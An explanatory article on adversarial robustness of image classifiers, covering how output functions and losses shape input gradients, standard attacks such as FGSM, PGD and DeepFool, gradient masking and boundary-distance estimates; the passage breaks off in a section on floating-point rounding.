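# How output normalisation and loss functions affect input gradients and adversarial robustness

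## Classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberate change to the pixels, often invisible to a person, can make a trained network return a wrong class. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to classify correctly despite such changes. The function that turns the network's raw scores into an output can affect robustness, as can the loss that compares this output with the correct answer during training. Both enter the gradient that most attacks follow. Changing either one can therefore make a network more robust, or it can disable the usual method of attack but leave the network as easy to fool as before.

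### From pixels to loss

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled colour photographs. Each picture is 32 pixels on a side with three colour channels, so the network receives a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The layers of the network turn $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are called logits and written $z$. For example, with only three classes, a photograph of a cat might produce logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, here cat. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others, here 4 − 2 = 2, and the network gets the picture wrong when the margin is below zero.

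Logits can be any real numbers. An output function maps them to the final output, and the usual one is softmax, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the cat picture, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 0.4, and softmax assigns probabilities of 0.876 to cat, 0.118 to dog and 0.006 to truck. The largest logit always receives the largest probability, so softmax never changes the predicted class.

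The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. With one correct class $y$, it reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that class, $L = -\log p_y$. The cat picture has a loss of −log 0.876, or about 0.13. The loss would be zero if the network gave the cat a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

During training, an optimiser changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise it. To decide how to change the picture, the attacker uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each number in the picture. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used in training, computes the whole list in one pass. The first factor in that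 computation is the logit gradient, which depends on the output function and the loss.

### Budgets and attackers

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for an input $x$ as an input $x'$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ and that the network misclassifies. This assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class, for example that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels are changed slightly.

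The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, measured in a chosen norm. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the most common for CIFAR-10, the attacker may shift all 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. (Papers write this budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on how they scale the pixels.) The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the summed squares, so an L2 budget lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in the other. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, but a change with the same L2 norm concentrated on a few pixels would exceed the L-infinity budget many times over.

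The boundary distance of a correctly classified picture is the size, in the chosen norm, of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. An adversarial example exists within the budget when the boundary distance is smaller than $\epsilon$, regardless of the attack used.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker doesn't have to keep every pixel within eight brightness steps of its original value. They still use them because a fixed budget makes claims precise enough to refute, and because a network that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

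A full threat model also states what the attacker wants and knows. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) describe a white-box attacker as one who has the architecture, parameters, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients, but cannot interfere with training. A black-box attacker has only a partial view of the model, such as the ability to send inputs and read the outputs. This can be enough to mount a successful attack. In experiments reported in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), attackers sent 800 queries to digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a substitute model on the outputs, and used the substitute to compute adversarial examples. Amazon's model misclassified 96% of these examples and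 Google's misclassified 89%.

Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not vice versa, so Carlini and colleagues take white-box attack as the proper test. This matters for output functions and losses because a white-box attacker can read the logits before the output function is applied and can maximise a loss other than the one used to train the network.

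### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as a straight line near the picture. If $g_k$ is the $k$-th entry of the input gradient and $\delta_k$ the change to the $k$-th pixel value, then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_k g_k \delta_k .$$

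Under an L-infinity budget every $\delta_k$ can range freely between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so the sum is largest when each $\delta_k$ takes the full $\epsilon$ with the sign of its own $g_k$. That is the whole attack:

1. Compute the input gradient of the loss at $x$, using the correct label.
2. Replace each entry by its sign, +1 or −1.
3. Multiply by $\epsilon$ and add the result to the picture: $x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.

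For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking the sign of each component. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as Fast Gradient L2.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because there are so many pixels. Each pixel changes very little, but the effects add up. The cat picture has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by the full budget of 8/255 gives a total change of about 96. If the margin were linear, an average slope of 0.021 per pixel value would therefore be enough to erase a margin of 2. Suppose the step changes the logits to 2.6 for cat, 2.9 for dog and −0.8 for truck. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.87, the margin falls to −0.3, and the network classifies the picture as a dog. In the 2014 experiments, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ pushed a shallow softmax classifier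 to 99.9% error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it pushed a convolutional network to 87% error on a preprocessed CIFAR-10. Both budgets are large by later standards.

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a gradient a million times smaller produces exactly the same step. The method fails when the computer rounds the gradient to zero or when the gradient has the wrong signs.

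For logistic regression, the straight-line assumption does no harm, and FGSM finds the worst change within the budget. For a deep network, the assumption fails over longer distances because the slopes change as the picture moves away from the original. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping every pixel back into the allowed range. They moved each pixel by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale and, under their rule, used ten steps for a budget of 8. Against an ImageNet classifier, BIM made better adversarial images than the single step at every budget below 48.

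Projected gradient descent, PGD, is nearly the same algorithm with a random starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

1. Start from $x$ plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
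4. Project back into the budget. For L-infinity, this means resetting any value that has drifted more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then, if there is computing time to spare, restart from new noise and keep the most damaging result.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary softmax networks with cross-entropy loss, some adversarially trained (trained on attacked pictures) and some not, so it may not carry over to networks with a different output function or loss.

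### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy, the usual summary of an attack, is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest available attack within the budget. Many papers use a looser version, accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that this measure is very sensitive to the attack's settings. Attack success rate is a related measure that counts only the inputs the network classified correctly before the attack.

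The aim is to measure the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that an input is robust if the correct class's logit stays above every other logit at every point within the budget. Nobody can check every point for an ordinary network, so in practice an attack searches for a counterexample. Finding one shows that the input is not robust, but if the attack finds none, one may still exist. Kurakin and colleagues noted early on that none of their methods is guaranteed to produce a misclassified image. So when an attack breaks a fraction $E$ of the test set, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) concludes only that at most $1 - E$ is robust.

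Stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. The network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM with a budget of 8, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and its boundary distances were the same in every test, so FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten points.

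The gap can be much wider. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a difference of more than 22 points between the bounds from a heavy PGD attack and the paper's own attack on an adversarially trained MNIST network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a CIFAR-10 defence that kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Attacks designed for that defence reduced its accuracy to about 11%.

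A verifier gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, input by input, that no change within the budget alters the class. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, since true robust accuracy lies between them. Most proposals for new output functions and losses come with no certificate, which leaves only the upper bound from attacks.

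Even an exact robust accuracy would be an average over the test set, and some inputs are much easier to attack than the average. Jung and Szyller mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones already near a decision boundary, and then attacked the trained network to make it predict their true classes. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this worked for 91% of the mislabelled images for which the network had learned the wrong label, compared with 37% for an ordinary attack on ordinary images. Images chosen for being near a boundary should be easier to push across it, so the selection explains part of the gap.

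### A longer distance or a lost signal

If replacing softmax or cross-entropy raises the robust accuracy measured with PGD, either the boundary distances have grown, so fewer adversarial examples exist within the budget, or the examples still exist but the attack no longer finds them. The rest of the subject depends on distinguishing these two cases.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) formalises the same two possibilities for networks trained against single-step attacks. Such training can produce a low loss at the attacked point in two ways. The highest loss anywhere in the perturbation budget may be low, or a much higher loss may exist elsewhere in the budget, which the attack misses because its linear approximation of the loss has become inaccurate. The training objective does not distinguish between these outcomes, and neither does a test that reuses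 the same attack.

If a trained network's output function alone is replaced with one that keeps the logits in the same order, every input keeps its predicted class, so the decision boundary does not move. Any gain in measured robust accuracy must then come from a weakened attack. Such a function, or a new loss, can move the boundary only by changing what the network learns in training.

This loss of signal is called gradient masking, a term that goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which applied it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. If the network's confidence in the correct class is constant in the immediate neighbourhood of an image, the gradient there is zero and gives an attacker no direction to follow. The image can still be vulnerable, because confidence may drop sharply just outside that neighbourhood.

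*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, undefended network to make its input gradient zero at almost every image. The function rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels, so its slope is zero except at the edges of the steps. FGSM then adds nothing to the image, and the robust accuracy measured under FGSM equals the clean accuracy. However, no pixel moves by more than 1/255, so the network works almost as before and remains about as easy to fool.

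Gradient masking can occur even when input gradients are not small. Tramèr and colleagues examined an adversarially trained ImageNet network whose input gradients were larger on average than those of the standard version (0.17 against 0.10), so a check that looked only for tiny gradients would have missed the masking. The loss curved so sharply around each image that the single-step and multi-step attacks pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the standard network.

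Gradient masking is common and often unintentional. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven depended on masked gradients. Using attacks that restored the gradient signal, they broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets specified for each defence. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, report that even with plain cross-entropy loss, PGD frequently overestimates robustness, and they trace much of the error to rounding in the computed gradient.

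## How the output function and the loss enter the input gradient

The chain rule splits the input gradient into a factor from the network's layers and a factor from the output function and the loss. Changing the second factor alone can shrink the gradient almost to zero without moving the decision boundary.

### The chain rule and p minus y

A network with $K$ classes computes $K$ logits, and each logit has its own slope for each pixel value. These slopes form the Jacobian of the logits, a matrix $J$ with one row per class and one column per pixel value, which means 10 rows and 3,072 columns on CIFAR-10. The loss depends on the picture only through the logits, so the input gradient is

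$$\nabla_x L = J^\top g = \sum_k g_k \nabla_x z_k , \qquad g = \nabla_z L .$$

The logit gradient $g$ has only $K$ entries, one per logit. The input gradient is the sum of the logits' gradients with respect to the pixels, each weighted by the corresponding entry of $g$. If every entry of $g$ is zero, the input gradient is zero, whatever the network's parameters are.

For softmax with cross-entropy, $g$ has a short closed form. Putting the softmax formula into $L = -\log p_y$ gives

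$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} .$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_k$ itself. The first term adds −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, the result is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k .$$

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, already call this a well-known result. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use it to save computing time in adversarial training, because one subtraction gives the logit gradient without another backward pass.

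The entries of $p - y$ always sum to zero, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves softmax unchanged. This allows a more telling form of the input gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y) .$$

Each term in the input gradient points in the direction that raises one wrong class's logit fastest relative to the correct class's, and is weighted by the probability of that wrong class. The weights add up to $1 - p_y$. With two classes, the input gradient is the gradient of the logit margin multiplied by $-(1 - p_y)$. It can therefore be small because the margin barely changes with the pixels or because the network is confident in the correct class.

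Suppose a photograph of a cat produces logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the logit gradient is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017). An attack that follows this gradient lowers the cat logit and raises the other two, with dog accounting for 73% of the combined weight on dog and truck.

The logit gradient also changes fairly slowly as the logits move. The second-derivative matrix of cross-entropy with respect to the logits has a norm of at most 1/2, a bound proved by You and Lee, so moving the logits by a distance of 1 changes $p - y$ by at most 0.5. If a tiny change to the picture sharply changes the direction of the input gradient, the cause lies in the layers, because either their Jacobian has changed or they have moved the logits a long way.

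### Ten times the logits

Multiplying the weights and biases of the network's last layer by 10 changes the logits for the cat picture to 40, 10 and 0. This scales every logit of every picture by the same factor, so their order stays the same and the network predicts the same class as before on every input.

The probability of dog drops from 0.047 to about $9 \times 10^{-14}$ and that of truck to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. These are now the weights in the input gradient. The Jacobian has grown tenfold, but the dog term of the input gradient is still about 50 billion times smaller than before. (Computers may round such numbers to zero, which the next section covers.) The gradient's direction also changes, because dog now has more than 99.99% of the weight and truck has almost no influence.

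Any adversarial example for one network is also an adversarial example for the other, at the same distance from the original picture, even though the second network's loss gradient is much smaller. The size of the loss gradient alone can therefore mislead as a measure of how sensitive a network is to its pixels.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that relies on the same invariance. The defence multiplies the logits by a fresh random positive number at each query, which makes the scores fluctuate and disrupts black-box attacks that search by comparing scores. The scaling cannot move the decision boundary, so any protection comes from denying the attacker reliable scores.

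### Fixed and retrained networks

Replacing the output function or loss of a trained network directly changes the logit gradient but leaves the network's weights and Jacobian fixed. This alters the path of an attack that follows that loss. A white-box attacker can avoid the effect by multiplying the same Jacobian by a different vector $g$.

The indirect effect arises in training. The optimiser changes the weights $\theta$ according to

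$$\nabla_\theta L = \left( \frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta} \right)^{\!\top} g ,$$

so the logit gradient also determines how strongly each training picture influences the weights. Another loss gives another $g$ at every step and leads to other weights, another Jacobian and possibly another decision boundary. Only this route can make a network more robust, at least when the output function preserves the order of the logits.

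The indirect effect can be large. In experiments on predictive coding networks, which learn by reducing prediction errors between layers, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that training with squared error instead of cross-entropy cut the average logit norm from 11.5 to 0.78. This nearly fifteenfold drop is not evidence of robustness, since dividing the cross-entropy network's logits by 15 would have reduced the norm about as much.

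Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, explain how the boundary itself might differ. Once a network separates its training data, it can lower the loss further by moving the boundary away from the nearest examples or by making the output change more steeply across the same boundary. Softmax puts no limit on the size of the weights, and in their small two-dimensional experiments the networks mostly made the output steeper. The probabilities of the training examples then approached 1, their logit gradients approached zero, and a badly placed boundary hardly moved in later epochs. Wang and Loog designed an output function, softRmax, to prevent this. Their argument is plausible for toy data, but experiments are needed to test whether it also holds for deep image classifiers.

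### Logit gradients of other losses

The table below gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits for nine combinations of output function and loss. Most follow in a line or two from the chain rule. With temperature, for example, the input to softmax is $z_k / T$ instead of $z_k$, so the derivative gains a factor of $1/T$. For squared error on probabilities, the error $p - y$ is multiplied by the Jacobian of softmax, whose entries are $\partial p_i / \partial z_k = p_i(\delta_{ik} - p_k)$, where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise.

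| Output function and loss | Logit gradient for class $k$ | Where it vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | $p_k - y_k$ | Nearly zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 |
| Softmax with temperature $T$, cross-entropy | $(p_k^{(T)} - y_k)/T$ | Nearly zero when the margin is many times $T$, or when $T$ is very large |
| No output function, squared error on logits | $z_k - y_k$ | Exactly zero when the correct logit is 1 and all others are 0 |
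| Softmax, squared error on probabilities | $p_k \left[ (p_k - y_k) - \sum_j p_j (p_j - y_j) \right]$ | Nearly zero when any class, right or wrong, has a probability close to 1 |
| No output function, multiclass hinge | −1 for the correct class, +1 for the largest wrong logit, 0 for the rest | Exactly zero when the margin exceeds 1 |
| Separate sigmoids, binary cross-entropy | $\sigma(z_k) - y_k$ | Nearly zero when the correct logit is far above 0 and all others are far below 0 |
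| Taylor softmax, cross-entropy | $(1 + z_k)/S$, minus $(1 + z_y)/t_y$ for the correct class | Shrinks slowly as the logits grow; exactly zero when every logit is −1 |
| Spherical softmax, cross-entropy | $2 z_k / \sum_j z_j^2$, minus $2 / z_y$ for the correct class | Shrinks slowly as the logits grow; exactly zero when every wrong logit is 0 |
| Sparsemax, sparsemax loss | $p_k - y_k$, with $p$ from sparsemax | Exactly zero when the margin is at least 1 |

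The squared errors here carry a factor of 1/2, the hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. In the Taylor softmax row, $t_k = 1 + z_k + z_k^2/2$ and $S$ is the sum of all $t_j$. The cat picture shows how far apart these gradients lie, before and after the tenfold increase in its logits:

| Output function and loss | Logits 4, 1, 0 | Logits 40, 10, 0 |
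|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 | −9×10⁻¹⁴, 9×10⁻¹⁴, 4×10⁻¹⁸ |
| The same with $T = 10$ | −0.059, 0.031, 0.028 | −0.0064, 0.0047, 0.0017 |
| Squared error on logits | 3, 1, 0 | 39, 10, 0 |
| Squared error on probabilities | −0.0061, 0.0048, 0.0013 | −2×10⁻²⁶, 2×10⁻²⁶, 4×10⁻³¹ |
| Multiclass hinge | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Separate sigmoids | −0.018, 0.731, 0.500 | −4×10⁻¹⁸, 1.000, 0.500 |
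| Taylor softmax | −0.082, 0.121, 0.061 | −0.0033, 0.0122, 0.0011 |
| Spherical softmax | −0.029, 0.118, 0 | −0.0029, 0.0118, 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The gradient of squared error on probabilities shrinks faster than that of cross-entropy, because the error passes back through a nearly flat softmax. At large margins, it is roughly proportional to the square of the cross-entropy gradient. It also shrinks when the network is confidently wrong, where the cross-entropy gradient is largest, so a badly misclassified picture has almost no influence on the weights during training.

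With squared error on logits, the gradient is large, but its first entry, for the cat logit, is positive. That logit is 4, already above its target of 1, so raising it further increases the loss. An attack that follows this gradient would therefore strengthen the correct class. In a network trained with squared error, the logits stay closer to their targets and this happens less often, but it can still happen on any picture whose correct logit is above 1.

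With the hinge loss, the gradient is exactly zero for any picture with a margin above 1, so a gradient-based attack that starts there does not move. Sparsemax behaves the same way. Martins and Astudillo introduced it as an output function that, unlike softmax, can assign a probability of exactly zero. It treats the logits as a point and returns the nearest point whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to 1. It does this by subtracting a threshold $\tau$ from every logit and setting negative results to zero, with $\tau$ chosen so that the results sum to 1.

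For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3 and sparsemax returns (1, 0, 0). Cross-entropy would be infinite whenever the correct class had a probability of zero, so Martins and Astudillo designed a loss for sparsemax whose logit gradient is again $p - y$. They prove that this loss is zero exactly when the correct logit exceeds every other by at least 1. Dividing the cat picture's logits by 10 changes the output to about (0.57, 0.27, 0.17). This makes the gradient nonzero again, which gives the attack a direction to follow, without changing the network's predicted class.

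Separate sigmoids treat each class as its own yes-or-no question, and the gradients for the wrong classes stay large after the tenfold increase. This loss treats the dog logit of 10 as a strong yes and the truck logit of 0 as undecided. However, the sigmoids are sensitive to a shift in the logits. Subtracting 20 from all three gives 20, −10 and −20, which leaves the ranking and the softmax output unchanged but reduces the largest entry of the gradient from 1 to about 0.00005.

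De Brébisson and Vincent (2015), in *An Exploration of Softmax Alternatives Belonging to the Spherical Loss Family*, studied Taylor softmax and spherical softmax for training efficiency, not robustness to attacks. A loss in the spherical family depends only on the correct class's logit, the sum of all logits and the sum of their squares, which can make training much faster when there are very many classes, as in language models with large vocabularies. Taylor softmax replaces each exponential with the first three terms of its Taylor series, $1 + z + z^2/2$. Spherical softmax replaces it with $z^2$ plus a small constant that keeps the gradients stable (the constant is zero in the tables). On clean CIFAR-10 images, Taylor softmax had an error of 8.07%, against 8.52% for softmax, but it did slightly worse than softmax on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

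Taylor softmax and spherical softmax both grow like a power of the logits, so their gradients shrink in proportion to $1/z$ instead of exponentially. Since the Jacobian grows as the logits do, the input gradient of spherical softmax is exactly the same for both versions of the cat network, and that of Taylor softmax is similar. However, neither function preserves the order of the logits. Taylor softmax gives a logit of −6 the same weight as a logit of 4, and spherical softmax ignores signs. Some predictions may therefore change if they are read from the output of either function on top of a finished softmax network, so the rule that a new output function leaves the boundary in place doesn't apply to these two.

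A loss can be invariant to both shifting and scaling the logits. In *The Z-loss* (de Brébisson and Vincent, 2016), the network standardises the logits of each picture by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and the loss then depends only on the standardised score of the correct class. Multiplying the logits by 10 divides the logit gradient by 10 and multiplies the Jacobian by 10, so the input gradient stays the same. However, the gradient is zero when the standardised score reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{K-1}$, which happens when all the wrong logits are equal and lower than the correct one. With two classes, the scores are always +1 and −1, so the gradient is zero except where the two logits are equal.

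### The first-order boundary distance

The size of the loss gradient depends heavily on the loss, so a measure of robustness has to come from the logits. Let $m_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x)$ be the lead of the correct class over class $j$. To make the network predict class $j$, an attacker has to reduce this lead to zero. If the logits were linear in the image, a perturbation $\delta$ would change the lead by $\nabla m_j \cdot \delta$, and the attacker would need $\nabla m_j \cdot \delta = -m_j$.

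Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can do:

$$|\nabla m_j \cdot \delta| \le \|\nabla m_j\|_* \, \|\delta\| .$$

The star marks the dual norm. For an L-infinity budget this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, because the best change shifts every pixel value by the full amount in whichever direction lowers the lead. The L2 norm is its own dual. The change must therefore have a size of at least $m_j / \|\nabla m_j\|_*$, and some change of exactly that size is enough. Taking the easiest wrong class gives the first-order boundary distance:

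$$\tilde d(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_*} .$$

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) derives this closed form for general norms. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows that it is exact for linear classifiers.

The wrong class that is easiest to reach may not have the second-largest logit. Suppose an image's cat logit exceeds its dog logit by 3 and its truck logit by 4. Suppose also that the difference between the cat and dog logit gradients has an L1 norm of 50, and the difference between the cat and truck gradients has an L1 norm of 100. The truck boundary is then nearer, at a distance of 4/100 = 0.04, compared with 3/50 = 0.06 for dog. Both distances exceed the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

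In the tenfold network, the leads are 30 and 40 and the gradient norms are 500 and 1,000, so both distances are unchanged. Rescaling affects neither the first-order distance nor the true one, but the cross-entropy gradient has nearly vanished. A small loss gradient alone is therefore not evidence of robustness.

A larger logit margin does not show that one network is more robust than another, because rescaling the logits can make the margin arbitrarily large. Within a single network, the margin can be informative. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) estimated boundary distances for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images with an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. In most of the adversarially trained networks it examined, images with larger margins tended to lie further from the boundary, with correlations of up to 0.86. This suggests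 that the gradient differences vary less from image to image than the margins do. The correlations were much weaker in two CIFAR-10 networks, both trained with methods that aim to increase the distance in input space directly.

### Logit gap and gradient gap

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, use the same ratio under an L-infinity budget. They call the numerator the logit gap and the denominator the gradient gap, and they list three ways to increase the ratio:

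- increase the logit gap;
- make the gradients of the wrong classes' logits smaller;
- align the gradients of the correct and wrong logits, so that a change that lowers one also lowers the other and their difference stays small.

Increasing the logit gap improves robustness only if the gradient gap grows more slowly. Multiplying the logits by 10 doesn't help, because it increases both gaps tenfold.

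Shafahi and colleagues then measured both gaps in networks with and without adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training narrowed the logit gap, though one might expect it to do the opposite. The gradient gap shrank far more, so the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap rose. They attribute the smaller logit gap to cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors heavily, so a network that sometimes misclassifies attacked pictures can lower its loss by keeping its logit gaps small. This led them to ask whether penalising large logits directly, without attacks in training, would shrink the gradients too.

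They also tested how well the ratio predicts accuracy under attack by counting the pictures whose first-order distance exceeds the budget. They used FGSM on the cross-entropy loss as the single-step attack.

| Network and budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Predicted from the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.3 | 7.05% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.3 | 95.25% | 56.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 13.33% | 0.0% |
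| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 8/255 | 56.22% | 54.97% |

The prediction is very close for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network but nearly 40 points too low for the MNIST one, where the budget is about ten times larger. Shafahi and colleagues call it a good ballpark figure on MNIST too, which overstates its accuracy. Even the close match on CIFAR-10 is limited evidence, because FGSM relies on the same linear approximation as the ratio. On the similar network of Mądry and colleagues, twenty steps of PGD lowered accuracy by about ten points more than FGSM did.

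### Where the straight line fails

Most image classifiers divide the input space into regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the pixels plus a constant. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) prove that the first-order distance is exact if the region around a picture extends at least as far as the decision boundary, but they add that this condition typically fails in practice. Even so, the median first-order distance in their ImageNet experiments was a realistic estimate of the distances that iterative attacks found. They had trained those networks with a penalty on the input gradient, which probably made the networks smoother than most.

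*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) found that the linear approximation breaks down much sooner in ordinary image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into feature vectors. The study moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures in random directions and recorded how far each had moved when its features first departed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. In seven encoders, the median was a root-mean-square change of between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels, where one gray level is one of the 255 brightness steps. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to eight gray levels, more than 25 times the highest of these medians.

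In the direction to which an encoder was most sensitive, the features departed from the linear prediction even earlier, and from the start they moved less than predicted. If logit margins behave the same way, the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary would often be too short in such directions. However, the study measured feature vectors, and a 10% error in predicting them does not necessarily make the distance estimate inaccurate.

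The first-order distance can also be far too large. If the staircase function from the previous section is applied before the network, the denominator of the ratio is zero at almost every picture, so the first-order distance is infinite even though the true distance has hardly changed. The ratio corrects for a misleading logit gradient but not for a misleading Jacobian.

One remedy is to recompute the straight line along the way. DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), does this:

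1. At the current picture, compute the logit difference and the gradient difference for every rival class.
2. Choose the class with the smallest ratio.
3. Move just far enough to reach that class's boundary, as the straight-line approximation places it.
4. Repeat from the new picture until the prediction changes, then lengthen the total change by 2% to cross the boundary.

Because DeepFool uses logit differences instead of a loss, its steps are the same for the original cat network and the tenfold one. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the L2 norm of DeepFool's changes averaged 3% of the picture's norm, compared with 13% for FGSM. This comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, since FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount and isn't designed to keep the L2 norm low. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that DeepFool tends to need more steps on pictures where the linear approximation fails sooner. The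 distance it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a shorter successful change may exist.

Hein and Andriushchenko obtain a lower bound by replacing the gradient difference at the picture with the largest one anywhere within a radius $R$. The lead cannot shrink faster than this maximum rate, so no attack smaller than the lead divided by that rate can succeed, provided it also stays within $R$. Like the first-order distance, the bound does not depend on logit scale. The largest gradient difference is hard to find, however. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it for networks with one hidden layer and noted that the computation required grows rapidly with each further layer.

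## Logit scale, temperature and vanishing gradients

Multiplying the cat picture's logits by 10 shrank dog's weight in the input gradient to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, which a computer can still store. With a factor of 35, the cat logit would lead the dog logit by 105, and the computer would return an input gradient of exactly zero. Under an L-infinity budget, FGSM and PGD still work with tiny gradients, but they can't change the input when every entry is zero. A zero gradient is the extreme form of saturation, in which a confident output leaves almost no logit gradient. Zero gradients have made several vulnerable networks look robust.

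### How the gradient rounds to zero

Image classifiers usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction, which gives about seven significant decimal digits. The spacing between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Just below 1 it is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so 1 − 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1, although the format can store 10⁻⁹ itself.

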